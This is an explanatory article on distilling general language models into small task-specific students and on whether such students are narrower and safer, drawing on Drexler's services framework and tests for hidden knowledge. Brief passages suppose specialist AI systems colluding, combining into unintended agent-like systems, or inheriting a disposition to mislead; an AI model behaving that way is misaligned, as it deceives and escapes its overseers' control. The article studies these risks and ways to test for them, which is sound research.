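# Distilling general AI models into small task-specific models

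## How a large model is distilled into a small one

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large general model, and the student is usually much smaller. Developers distil because large models are slow and expensive to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that serving one model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a network) takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory. A task-specific student, which does a single defined job such as sorting news headlines into 35 classes, can run on a small fraction of that. Whether such a student could be made to do other jobs, and whether it keeps the teacher's hazards, depends a good deal on how its developers built it.

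A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Software generates a sentence by picking a token using these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. A classifier also turns logits into probabilities, but from a shorter list with one logit per class.

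Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, credits this stage with teaching the model language use, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to follow instructions or do a particular job. Most distillation of language models is fine-tuning on answers supplied by a teacher model instead of a person.

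### Soft targets

A classifier is ordinarily trained on one correct label per example. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a trained network gives to the wrong labels also contain some information about which objects resemble each other. For a picture of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" is tiny, but still many times larger than the probability of "carrot". They therefore trained the student on the teacher's full distribution of probabilities, which they called soft targets. This extended earlier work on model compression by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

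A confident teacher makes this awkward. It puts nearly all the probability on one class, and the small remainders hardly affect the training. Hinton and his co-authors got round the problem with a temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax converts it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is the resulting probability. T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher values of T flatten the distribution. Suppose a teacher sorts headlines into three classes and produces logits of 8, 4 and 0 for a headline about one company buying a minority stake in another.

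| Class | Logit | Bare label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 8 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Partnership | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Lawsuit | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

From the bare label, the student learns only that the headline belongs under "acquisition". From the soft targets at T = 4, it also learns that the headline looks a good deal like a partnership and much less like a lawsuit. A second headline, about a court blocking a takeover, might get logits of 8, 0 and 4. Its bare label would also be "acquisition", but its soft targets would give "lawsuit" a higher probability than "partnership".

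Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from what it should be. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, write the usual mixture as

L = α · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − α) · CE(label, student)

CE is the cross-entropy on the label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over classes of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Many authors use cross-entropy with soft targets instead of KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the two differ only by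 the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, so minimising one minimises the other.

Suppose one student reproduces the teacher's logits for the minority-stake headline exactly, while another swaps the logits for "partnership" and "lawsuit". Both give "acquisition" a probability of 0.982, so the label term is the same for both, about 0.018. At T = 4, the KL term is zero for the first student and 0.155 for the second, or about 2.5 after multiplying by T². At T = 1, the second student's KL term would be only 0.07.

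The gradient of the soft-target term with respect to a student logit is (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ), where qᵢ is the student's softened probability. At high temperature, qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks roughly as 1/T, so the gradient falls as 1/T². Multiplying the term by T² keeps the relative weight of the two loss terms roughly constant when a developer changes the temperature. If the logits are centred on zero, minimising the soft-target term at high temperature amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly.

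Hinton and colleagues computed the label term at T = 1 and generally got their best results by giving it considerably less weight than the soft targets. The best weight still has to be found by trial and error. Sander and colleagues reported that dropping the label worked best, but withdrew the finding after discovering an error in how their code computed the cross-entropy.

The early evidence came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained without distillation made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias towards answering "3" was much too low. After they raised the bias, it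 got 98.6% of the threes right, because the teacher's probabilities on other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like. This suggests that leaving a topic out of a student's training data may not stop the student from learning it, though the network was very small and the classes were all closely related.

When the teacher is a language model, its soft targets are a full probability distribution over the vocabulary at every position in the text. Training on them requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling its model as a service may not provide. The standard method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, so that their distributions cover the same outcomes. Soft targets can also take up a lot of storage. In *Domain Specific Specialization in Low-Resource Settings*, Aslan and Erdoğmus (2026) wanted a student that would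 answer questions about a Turkish university's regulations. They found that saving the teacher's full logits would take 2.5 terabytes, and trained the student on teacher-written text instead.

### Labels, text and reasoning from the teacher

The simplest form of distillation is training on the teacher's written output. The teacher produces a class, a summary or an answer for each input, and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. The student doesn't get the extra information in the teacher's probabilities, but the method works with almost any pair of models and any commercial fine-tuning service. Less information is lost with long outputs than with single labels, because enough text sampled from the teacher reflects the teacher's distribution.

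In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the teacher and its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions as students. They gave the teacher a long prompt written for each task, for instance one that told it to reason in steps before answering. They then kept only the final answer and trained the student to produce it from a short, plain prompt. The deployed student costs less per query because the model is smaller and its prompt is shorter. On some datasets, the students matched or exceeded the accuracy the teacher reached from a plain prompt with no worked examples. However, Thinking Machines notes that a student trained by imitation can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

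A student can also train on reasoning that the teacher writes out. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a woman who has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to know how much more she needs to cover a room that measures 11 feet by 15. The answer alone shows a student very little, but a rationale that begins by stating that area is length times width contains the rule, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to infer.

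Distilling step-by-step trains the student on two tasks at once. For the same input, a marker in front determines whether the student must produce the label or the teacher's rationale. The loss is the label loss plus λ times the rationale loss. At deployment the student produces only the label, so the rationales add no computation. On ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 220-million-parameter student scored 49.6% with the two tasks separate, compared with 43.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 43.5% when it had to write the rationale and label as one string.

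In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter student, built on Google's T5 model, that outperformed the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on ANLI. PaLM was given a few worked examples in its prompt, and the student was trained on 80% of the available data. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same T5 model did not match PaLM even with all of the data. In that comparison, people had written the labels and PaLM supplied only the rationales. When PaLM supplied the labels too, beating it on ANLI took an 11-billion-parameter student and half the unlabelled data. On a set of arithmetic word problems with only 800 examples, even the larger student did not beat PaLM until the researchers added problems from a second collection. The results showed that a small model could outperform a general one of its day on a chosen task, but they did not measure how well the student performed on other tasks.

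Later work has combined soft targets with written reasoning. In the NVIDIA study *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) trained a student to match the teacher's soft targets over an entire written response, with the reasoning first and the label last. Training was unstable at first because the label takes up a few tokens and the reasoning hundreds, so the label had little effect on the loss. They fixed this by averaging the loss separately over the reasoning and the label, then weighting the two averages equally.

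### Correcting the student's own outputs

All of this trains the student on text it did not write, but in use it must continue from its own output. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, the half-finished answer is unlike anything in its training, and the next step is more likely to go wrong as well. Song and Zheng trace the concern to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε per step can, in the worst case, produce a total error that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps. This hardly affects a one-word classification but can seriously degrade a long chain of reasoning.

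On-policy distillation addresses the problem by training the student on its own answers. The student generates an answer, the teacher computes a probability for each token in it, and training lowers the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher assigns a much lower probability than the student did. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. It compares on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

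In one of its examples, a 4-billion-parameter student was asked how many ice cubes remain whole in a frying pan and treated the question as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what came before. A method that checks only final answers could not have located the mistake.

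The loss above uses forward KL divergence, but reverse KL is commonly used here. Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution, which pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might produce. Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution and penalises the student for outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. A student too small to match the teacher fully therefore tends to spread its probability thinly over many outputs when trained with forward KL, and to concentrate on one of the teacher's ways of answering when trained with reverse KL.

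To isolate the effect of training a student on its own text, Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher and student of the same size in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). The teacher, fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics problems, solved 20.5% of them, and the student initially solved 14.4%. Training on student-written answers worked better than training on a fixed set, and the distilled students outscored their teacher.

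On-policy distillation has spread largely because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a student that scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and used 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% and used 1,800 hours. Developers usually train on teacher-written text first and then use on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a later family that also handles images, describes a first phase in which small models learn basic reasoning from teacher-written responses, and a second in which the student writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's logits on them.

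A stronger teacher does not always make a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments that held the student's size and training budget fixed. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then made the student worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that the two models need compatible thinking patterns and that the teacher must offer something the student has not already seen in training.

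### Pruning and low-rank adapters

Work on task-specific students also often uses pruning, a separate technique that removes parts of a trained network. Width pruning removes individual neurons or attention heads (the components that relate one token to others), and depth pruning removes whole layers. To choose layers, Ghita and colleagues compared the network's internal state before and after each one, and first removed those that changed it least. The pruned network then serves as the student, and distillation from the original model repairs some of the damage caused by pruning.

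A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze a model's existing weights and trained only a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The paper tested this on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries. A rank-4 correction to it, in which B has four columns and A has four rows, has about 98,000. The saved file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

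An adapter reduces what developers train and store for each task, but the full model is still needed at run time. Subtracting the adapter's update, BA, recovers the original weights exactly, so the resulting specialist is still the general model with a removable correction applied.

### From task to deployed student

The study by Ghita and colleagues follows a task-specific student through nearly every stage. The task was to assign each financial headline to one of 34 event types or to "other". Domain experts would normally draw up such a list and label a few hundred examples, the only ones labeled by hand. Developers use these examples to adjust the teacher's prompt and check its answers.

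The next step is to gather inputs. A company may have years of real headlines, but good public collections are scarce, so the NVIDIA team had a 30-billion-parameter model write them. After the team removed near-duplicates, 500,000 headlines remained. Sander and colleagues generated whole exercises from hand-written seed prompts. They acknowledge this as a weakness, because a topic missing from the seeds may well be missing from the data.

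The teacher then labels the inputs. Ghita and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as their teacher after finding that it performed about as well on this task as models with up to 405 billion. Paying for the largest teacher may be unnecessary for a narrow task.

Developers then filter the teacher's output, because students copy their teachers' mistakes. The NVIDIA team discarded failed generations. Sander and colleagues had the model that wrote the exercises grade them against a rubric. This check was lenient because the model was grading its own work, and it removed fewer than one in ten exercises. Developers can be stricter when answers are verifiable. The Qwen team filtered the model-written reasoning used to train its larger models, discarding responses with wrong final answers, heavy repetition, evident guessing or a summary that contradicted the reasoning.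 It also removed responses that too closely resembled the questions reserved for testing.

Developers also choose whether the student starts with pretrained or random weights, and in most current work they choose pretrained ones. Ghita and colleagues made their student by pruning the teacher. When they cut it to 16% of its size in one step and distilled once, it scored 0.713 on the headline task (macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores over the classes and has a maximum of 1). Four rounds of pruning and distilling to the same size raised the score to 0.776.

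Scores like these measure agreement with the teacher, Qwen3-32B, because the "right" answers in the test also came from it. A student that corrected one of the teacher's errors would therefore score lower. The teacher's own labels also vary: when it reasoned before answering, its labels matched those from another session only about 88% of the time, because tiny rounding differences build up over long outputs. To keep the test labels stable, the team took them from a single run with reasoning switched off. An unpruned copy of the teacher, distilled the same way, then scored only 0.847. The team attributes that shortfall, about twice the further loss from compression, to shifts caused by the training process. Some of it may instead reflect the labels, since the training labels were produced with reasoning and the test labels without it. A test set labelled by people would separate these possibilities.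 For summaries and conversation, where no single answer is right, Shirgaonkar and colleagues combined human grading with grading by a language model.

Before release, developers often shrink the student further by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Sander and colleagues cut a 3-billion-parameter student from 6 gigabytes to 3 this way, making it small enough for some portable devices. After release, the student runs without its teacher.

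## The argument that distilled specialists would be safer

Some safety researchers favor small specialist models because they might be safer than general ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists distillation from a generalist model as one way to build a narrow AI system. It argues that people might operate such a system safely, even one that acts on its own, if its limited abilities made loss of control unlikely enough. Eric Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) had already developed the idea in much more detail, although it used "distillation" to mean something other than training a student on a teacher's outputs.

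### Drexler's scheme

Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, partly in response to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI systems that far surpass people and pursue goals of their own. He assumed a hard case in which AI systems can design better AI systems, nobody can tell what those systems know or how they work, and nobody has solved how to control them, but people are going to use them anyway. He wanted a way to get useful work out of such technology while gaining time to find a lasting solution.

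His first step sets the powerful system to work on making a smaller version of itself:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The first "initial AI" rewrites the second to produce a new system. The metric favors a shorter description of that system, measured roughly by the number of bits needed to write it down. The new system must also pass a broad set of tests, but it takes them only after a course of instruction. It can therefore drop almost everything the original has learned, as long as it keeps the ability to learn.

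Drexler compares this to an infant, who can learn any language but is born without a vocabulary. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space, is easy to teach later and is impossible to guess, since a general ability to learn languages doesn't indicate whether the words will be English or Chinese. The same is true of history, most of biology and even physical facts such as the mass of the electron. Mathematics, logic and computer science would partly remain, because learning depends on them.

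Drexler expected compression to remove dangerous plans too, because a specific plan for acting on the world must contain facts about the world. A hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery that the learner needs, but Drexler argued that the rewriting process would build new, compact machinery to do the same job and could discard the needlessly complex original without understanding it. This is less reassuring if the hostile system is also doing the rewriting. In that case, he proposed returning to a version saved before the trouble began and redoing the development from there.

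The next step is what Drexler called knowledge metering, or control over the information a system receives. Developers give the compact learner some generic practice in learning, make copies, and teach each copy one specialty from material they have audited. One copy might learn to solve the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft without encountering language or politics. The audit has to cover what the learner could infer as well as what it reads. Drexler thought this would be manageable in some technical fields, but that it might be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a learner could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world.

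Developers then distil each specialist a second time, now scoring it on a stream of tasks from its own domain. This removes knowledge the domain does not require, and can also remove the ability to learn more. Finally, the specialist starts every task from the same saved state, so it cannot accumulate information from earlier tasks. A long run of engineering orders, for example, might otherwise reveal a good deal about the customers and their plans.

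A specialist this narrow is not much use alone, so Drexler proposed combining several, and gave the example of an engineering design system. Suppose a user wants a lighter bracket for an aircraft engine. A "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses the requirements in the user's language and the vocabulary of the field, and produces annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A second specialist turns these into a formal physical description. Others generate candidate brackets and test them, with help from a simulation service. If two requirements conflict, an explainer translates the problem into terms the bot can present to the user. A curator keeps a catalogue of novel designs that perform well, which the generators can search next time. The system as a whole therefore learns from experience, but Drexler intended it to learn only engineering designs.

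### How present practice differs

Drexler's first step transfers the ability to learn, but not the knowledge, to a new system. Ordinary distillation does nearly the opposite. The student learns the teacher's answers, and developers seldom check whether the student could learn a different subject.

Another difference is that Drexler's specialist starts almost empty, so its teachers can list what they put in. Today's developers usually start from weights trained on an enormous range of text, or prune the teacher itself, as Ghita and colleagues did. They can inspect the 500,000 headlines they train on, but they have no comparable list of what was already in the weights. The training material also comes from a model whose contents nobody has audited.

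| Drexler's technique | Purpose | Nearest present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence distillation | Limit what the learner knows at the start | None in common use |
| Knowledge metering | Limit what it receives in training | Selecting and filtering task data |
| Second distillation | Remove what the domain does not require | Pruning and distilling for one task |
| Restarting from a saved state | Limit what it retains between tasks | Keeping weights fixed after release |
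| Composition | Make specialists useful in practice | Joining several models in one service |

In 2015 Drexler could reasonably claim that his scheme suited the way researchers already worked. They wrote a compact specification for a network, then gave it knowledge by training it on a known dataset. He acknowledged that learning ability and knowledge might later become entangled, and proposed the first step of his scheme as the way to separate them. Pretraining has since thoroughly entangled them, and the first step is still the only one with no practical counterpart.

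### A world of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler moved from a safety procedure to a general picture of where AI was heading, which he called comprehensive AI services. General intelligence would belong to a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. Some of these systems develop new services, so the collection can eventually do anything a single general AI could, and nobody has to build an all-purpose agent (a system that pursues goals by acting in the world). *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives an example in which one service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third makes decisions. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent.

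Drexler gave two reasons to expect the individual services to be narrow. First, optimizing a design for one purpose makes it worse at others, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. He expected the same of AI systems when every unneeded ability added to their developers' costs. Second, a system can't use facts that it never received and can't infer. No amount of reasoning about physics, for example, would produce the text of a Wikipedia article.

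However, Drexler also argued that a service could be safe without being narrow in what it knows. A good translator needs to know about sports, chemistry and human motives, but its job is still only to turn one text into another. On this view, the limits of the task make the service safe, and distillation need not remove any knowledge. Drexler mentioned a Google translation network that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a network built for one, and performed nearly as well. In hindsight, this was an early sign that a network could be broader without being much larger.

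### Foundation models and Barnett's reply

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after the 2019 report appeared. Four years later, Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to mean that companies would train a separate model from scratch for every task, though he granted that Drexler may not have meant this. Such a plan makes sense when training takes little compute, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

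Barnett illustrated the point with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion.

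Barnett argued that companies would still specialize models because general ones cost more to run. After fine-tuning a model for a task, a company would want to compress it as much as it could while keeping performance acceptable. He expected compression to work for translation but much less well for the job of a chief executive, which may require very general abilities. Language Log's *Little Models, Language and otherwise* describes a similar 2025 proposal to use arrays of small specialist models wherever software repeats a few tasks with little variation.

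Small specialist models would still have a place under this argument, but they would be distilled from general models. Most of the important models would descend from a few foundation models, and Barnett warned that a problem in one of these might carry over to its descendants throughout the economy. He thought this danger might be roughly offset because development would be concentrated in a few firms and so easier to control.

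Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and thought its main structure had held up. He conceded that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas one language model could translate, summarize, converse and write code. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than he had supposed. But he thought the ease of adapting language models supported his case, because a general model makes specialists easier to produce. In his view, fine-tuning and prompting kept the adapted models to their tasks, though imperfectly.

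His more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, still describes specialized systems that perform bounded tasks, with models that do not learn while in use. It also anticipates methods that would move knowledge from a model's weights into explicit stores that people can update. If these methods work, they would restore some of the separation between knowledge and ability that the 2015 scheme required.

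### Four premises

Applied to the students that developers build today, the safety argument needs four premises:

1. A task needs only part of the teacher's knowledge.
2. Distillation transfers that part and leaves the rest.
3. The dangerous properties lie in the rest.
4. The service built around the student stays narrow.

Researchers can test whether a task needs only part of the teacher's knowledge by shrinking a student in stages and measuring its score on the task and on unrelated subjects each time. If the task score holds up while the others collapse, the task didn't depend on those subjects. If the scores always fall together, it looks doubtful that the task needs only part of the teacher's knowledge. The result is likely to differ between sorting headlines and translating novels. A network might also need broad training to learn a skill that it can then perform with very little knowledge.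 Work by Michaud and colleagues on narrow AI is relevant to that possibility.

It is harder to establish whether the student lacks the teacher's other abilities. Drexler's argument applies only where keeping an unused ability has some disadvantage. Fine-tuning on headlines penalizes wrong labels but not knowledge of chemistry, which may remain in the pretrained weights without any disadvantage unless the developer also makes the student smaller. Asking the student about chemistry isn't a reliable test, because a model that has learned to answer everything with a headline label may still have knowledge it doesn't show. A relearning test is a better check. Researchers briefly fine-tune the student on chemistry and compare its progress with that of a similar network that never learned any. Equal progress would be good evidence that the knowledge is gone, while much faster progress by the student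 would count against the premise that distillation removes it.

Researchers also need to know where any leftover ability came from. They can train two students on the same teacher outputs, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. An ability that appears only in the pretrained student probably came from its starting weights. If both students have it, it must have come from the teacher's outputs, much as Hinton's student learned from its teacher's outputs about a digit missing from its training data.

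The claim that the dangerous properties lie in the part of the teacher that distillation leaves out covers both knowledge and traits. Knowledge of how to culture a pathogen takes up space in a model, so Drexler's reasoning about compression applies to it reasonably well. A trait such as a disposition to mislead might take up very little space, and could affect everything the teacher writes, including its answers on the student's own task. Researchers can test for this by giving a teacher a known trait, distilling that teacher on unrelated material, and comparing the student with one distilled from an unmodified teacher. A difference between the two students would refute the claim for that trait.

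Some tasks require dangerous knowledge. A student model that screens DNA orders for pathogens, for example, has to recognize pathogens. Distillation might also fail to transfer protective properties, such as the habit of refusing harmful requests. Evidence for the premise would therefore have to show that distillation reduces hazards while preserving safeguards.

Only products in use can show whether the service stays narrow. If the surrounding software accepts only one of 35 labels from the student, the service is narrow whatever the weights contain. It becomes broader if its operators allow free text, connect the student to other tools or pass hard cases to a general model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a worry of Bostrom and the writer Gwern that the incentives to make specialized tools more general will be too strong, because a tool that does more tasks is more useful.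 Services that kept the same inputs, outputs and permissions for years would suggest that the worry is overstated.

If distillation turns out to leave much of the teacher's breadth in the student, the argument can still draw on Drexler's point about translation, that broad knowledge may do no harm inside a bounded task. It would then depend heavily on the limits placed on the student, and on nobody taking the weights and using them for something else.

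### Safe components in a risky system

Even if every premise holds for each student, a system made of many students could still be dangerous, as Drexler himself objected in 2015. Engineering teams and market economies achieve very broad abilities by combining specialists, and he saw no reason why AI systems could not do the same. He concluded that his techniques could not ensure safety on their own, because someone could use them to assemble a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. He included engineering in this concern, placing circuit design on a continuum with strategic planning because both involve choosing means to an end.

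In 2019 Drexler added that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) starts from this possibility and argues that artificial general intelligence may first arrive as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. Testing students individually would not detect an ability that they have only in combination.

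Specialists might also collude, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes as a weakness of narrow AI. Drexler expected collusion to be easier among a few systems with similar histories and objectives that deal with each other repeatedly. He thought designers could prevent it fairly easily by using many different systems, building some to find fault with the others, and giving each only the information it needs and no memory of earlier tasks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on the same kind of structure, so that no single component has to be trustworthy.

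Distillation makes that variety harder to get. Students that learn from the same teacher or start from the same foundation model have similar training histories. A critic and a planner with a common teacher might overlook the same mistake without colluding. A developer who wants them to check each other may need to use different teachers and starting weights.

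## What it means for a student to be narrower and safer

A student can be narrow in at least four senses, and it can be narrow in one without being narrow in the others.

| Sense | Meaning | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | The system can emit only certain outputs | Inspect the surrounding software and try to get past it | The list or domain of permitted outputs |
| Narrow performance | The student scores poorly off its task | Ordinary benchmarks | The same model before distillation, and a general model of the student's size |
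| Narrow content | Neither prompting nor reading the student's internals brings out anything more | Varied prompts, repeated sampling, probes | The same network with random weights |
| Narrow after retraining | Lost skills return no faster than in a model that never had them | Relearning test | A matched model that never had the skill |

### Outputs and test scores

The interface is the easiest of these to check. Reading a few lines of code is enough to confirm that a headline classifier's software accepts only the 35 labels.

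A service that produces free text has no such list. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proposed a mathematical bound instead. A general model drafts a response. A small guide model, trained from scratch on text from the permitted domain, then computes how probable that response is. The software releases the draft only if the general model's probability is not too many times larger than the guide's, and it gives up after T rejected drafts. For a response y that is N tokens long, this guarantees

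P(y | any prompt) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability and k sets how strict the filter is. The guide never sees the prompt, so an attacker cannot manipulate it.

Suppose k = 4 and T = 1, and the guide for a health chatbot gives each token of a 20-token tip on tax fraud a probability of 1 in 1,024. The guide's probability for the whole tip is 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the chatbot's probability of producing it is at most 2⁻¹²⁰. If each token of a health answer gets a probability of 1 in 8, the bound is above 1 and doesn't restrict the chatbot.

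The bound covers one exact wording at a time, but any wording of the tip would serve an attacker. Nobody can list every wording, so Emde and colleagues estimated the worst case from samples of off-topic text. One of their systems paired a general model of about 2 billion parameters with a 34-million-parameter guide trained on Shakespeare. The filter narrows what such a system can output without removing anything from the general model behind it.

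Comparing a model's ordinary test scores before and after distillation shows whether its performance has narrowed. In two papers, specialized training did not make the students' performance narrow. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) trained small models to carry out multi-step tasks. A 4-billion-parameter student's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, fell from 72.7% to 71.3%, while its average over four general tests rose slightly. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distilled students on a single reasoning puzzle, and their accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed within 2% of where it started.

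An average can also hide a large drop in one skill. When *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on data about human cognition, mathematics accuracy fell by 25 percentage points in the smallest model and 12 in one with 14 billion parameters. Average scores on language and cognitive tasks changed by no more than 2 points. Off-task performance is therefore a set of scores, and a student can be narrow in mathematics but not in language.

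### Knowledge that a model does not show

A model that scores low on a task may still have the knowledge it needs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on facts about invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on a new set of people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Yet even after the model had finished training on the new people, retraining it on half of the original questions raised its accuracy on the other half to about 96%. The retraining did not include the answers to that other half, so the model must have kept them.

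In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden facts without retraining. They found that fine-tuning on new facts can push the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but largely preserves the differences between them. Working with OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted its largest component. This restored most of the lost facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect.

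According to Palit and colleagues, this kind of forgetting occurs when the training inputs are similar and the new answers use a small part of the vocabulary. Headline classification seems to fit, since every prompt has the same form and every answer is one of 35 labels. They did not test classifiers, but if a headline student fails at chemistry, its chemistry knowledge might well be hidden in this way. Anyone who has both the student and the public model it came from could try the same subtraction, unless the developer has pruned the student into a different shape.

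Repeated sampling is another way to look for hidden knowledge, but it misses some. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to judge whether an answer was correct. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. By this measure, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method using only the models' output probabilities, with the gap ranging from 14% to 57% across the models. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

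Probes can also give false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained one to read the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights, and the probe did better than expected for a network containing nothing useful. The paper recommends also running every such analysis on a randomized copy of the network. An older check, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gives words arbitrary labels that only the probe could learn. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

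### Testing by retraining

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained the comparison model needed for a relearning test from scratch, on the same kind of data with the unwanted material left out. The unwanted skill was Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery, since an attacker would also try several settings.

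Such a baseline is rarely practical for a commercial model, because it requires filtering all of the pretraining data and training again. Comparing the student with a randomly initialized network is easier but overestimates how much the student has retained. A pretrained student would learn chemistry faster than a random network even if its training data had contained no chemistry, because it can already process text.

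Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure relearning in bits of information instead of training steps. They record the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, add these up, and subtract the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

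Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two students guess at random on four-option chemistry questions before retraining, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach 0.2 bits by the end of 1,000 examples. If the first gets there after one example and the second improves steadily throughout, their excess description lengths are 1.8 bits and about 900 bits. The first student almost certainly had the ability already, even though both scored the same before retraining.

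*Bits That Count* applied this measure to a range of models and tasks and found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes took only one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

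Students trained on headlines are harder to evaluate because they may have to relearn how to answer a question before their chemistry ability can be measured. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Giving the comparison model the same headline training would also help.

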